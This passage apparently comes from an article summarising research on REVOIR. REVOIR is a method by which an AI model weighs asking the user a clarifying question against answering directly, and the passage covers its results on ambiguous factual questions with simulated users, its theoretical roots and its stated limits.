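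They also tested the methods on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. When the user could correct a wrong answer, the assistant could learn what she meant by answering first. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting her corrections, while every other method needed more. Models that relied on general-purpose reasoning did not match REVOIR. With GPT-5.4-mini, more reasoning effort usually led to very few questions and did not reliably improve the answers. This slightly supports Shah's view that a capable trained model won't necessarily reason like a good assistant.

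REVOIR takes its central idea from decision theorists of the 1960s. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove a version of Good's theorem for the assistant's questions. The shared reward and the hidden goal come from the assistance game, but Fern and colleagues' model already had both. REVOIR uses a language model to imitate the user instead of solving for her policy.

Engineers wrote REVOIR's comparison between asking and acting, so the assistant doesn't have to learn it in training, which partly answers Shah. But a trained model still supplies the possible intentions, their scores and the simulated answers. If those intentions don't include what the user really wants, the comparison won't help her. The experiments also used simulated users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that tests with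 real users should come next.
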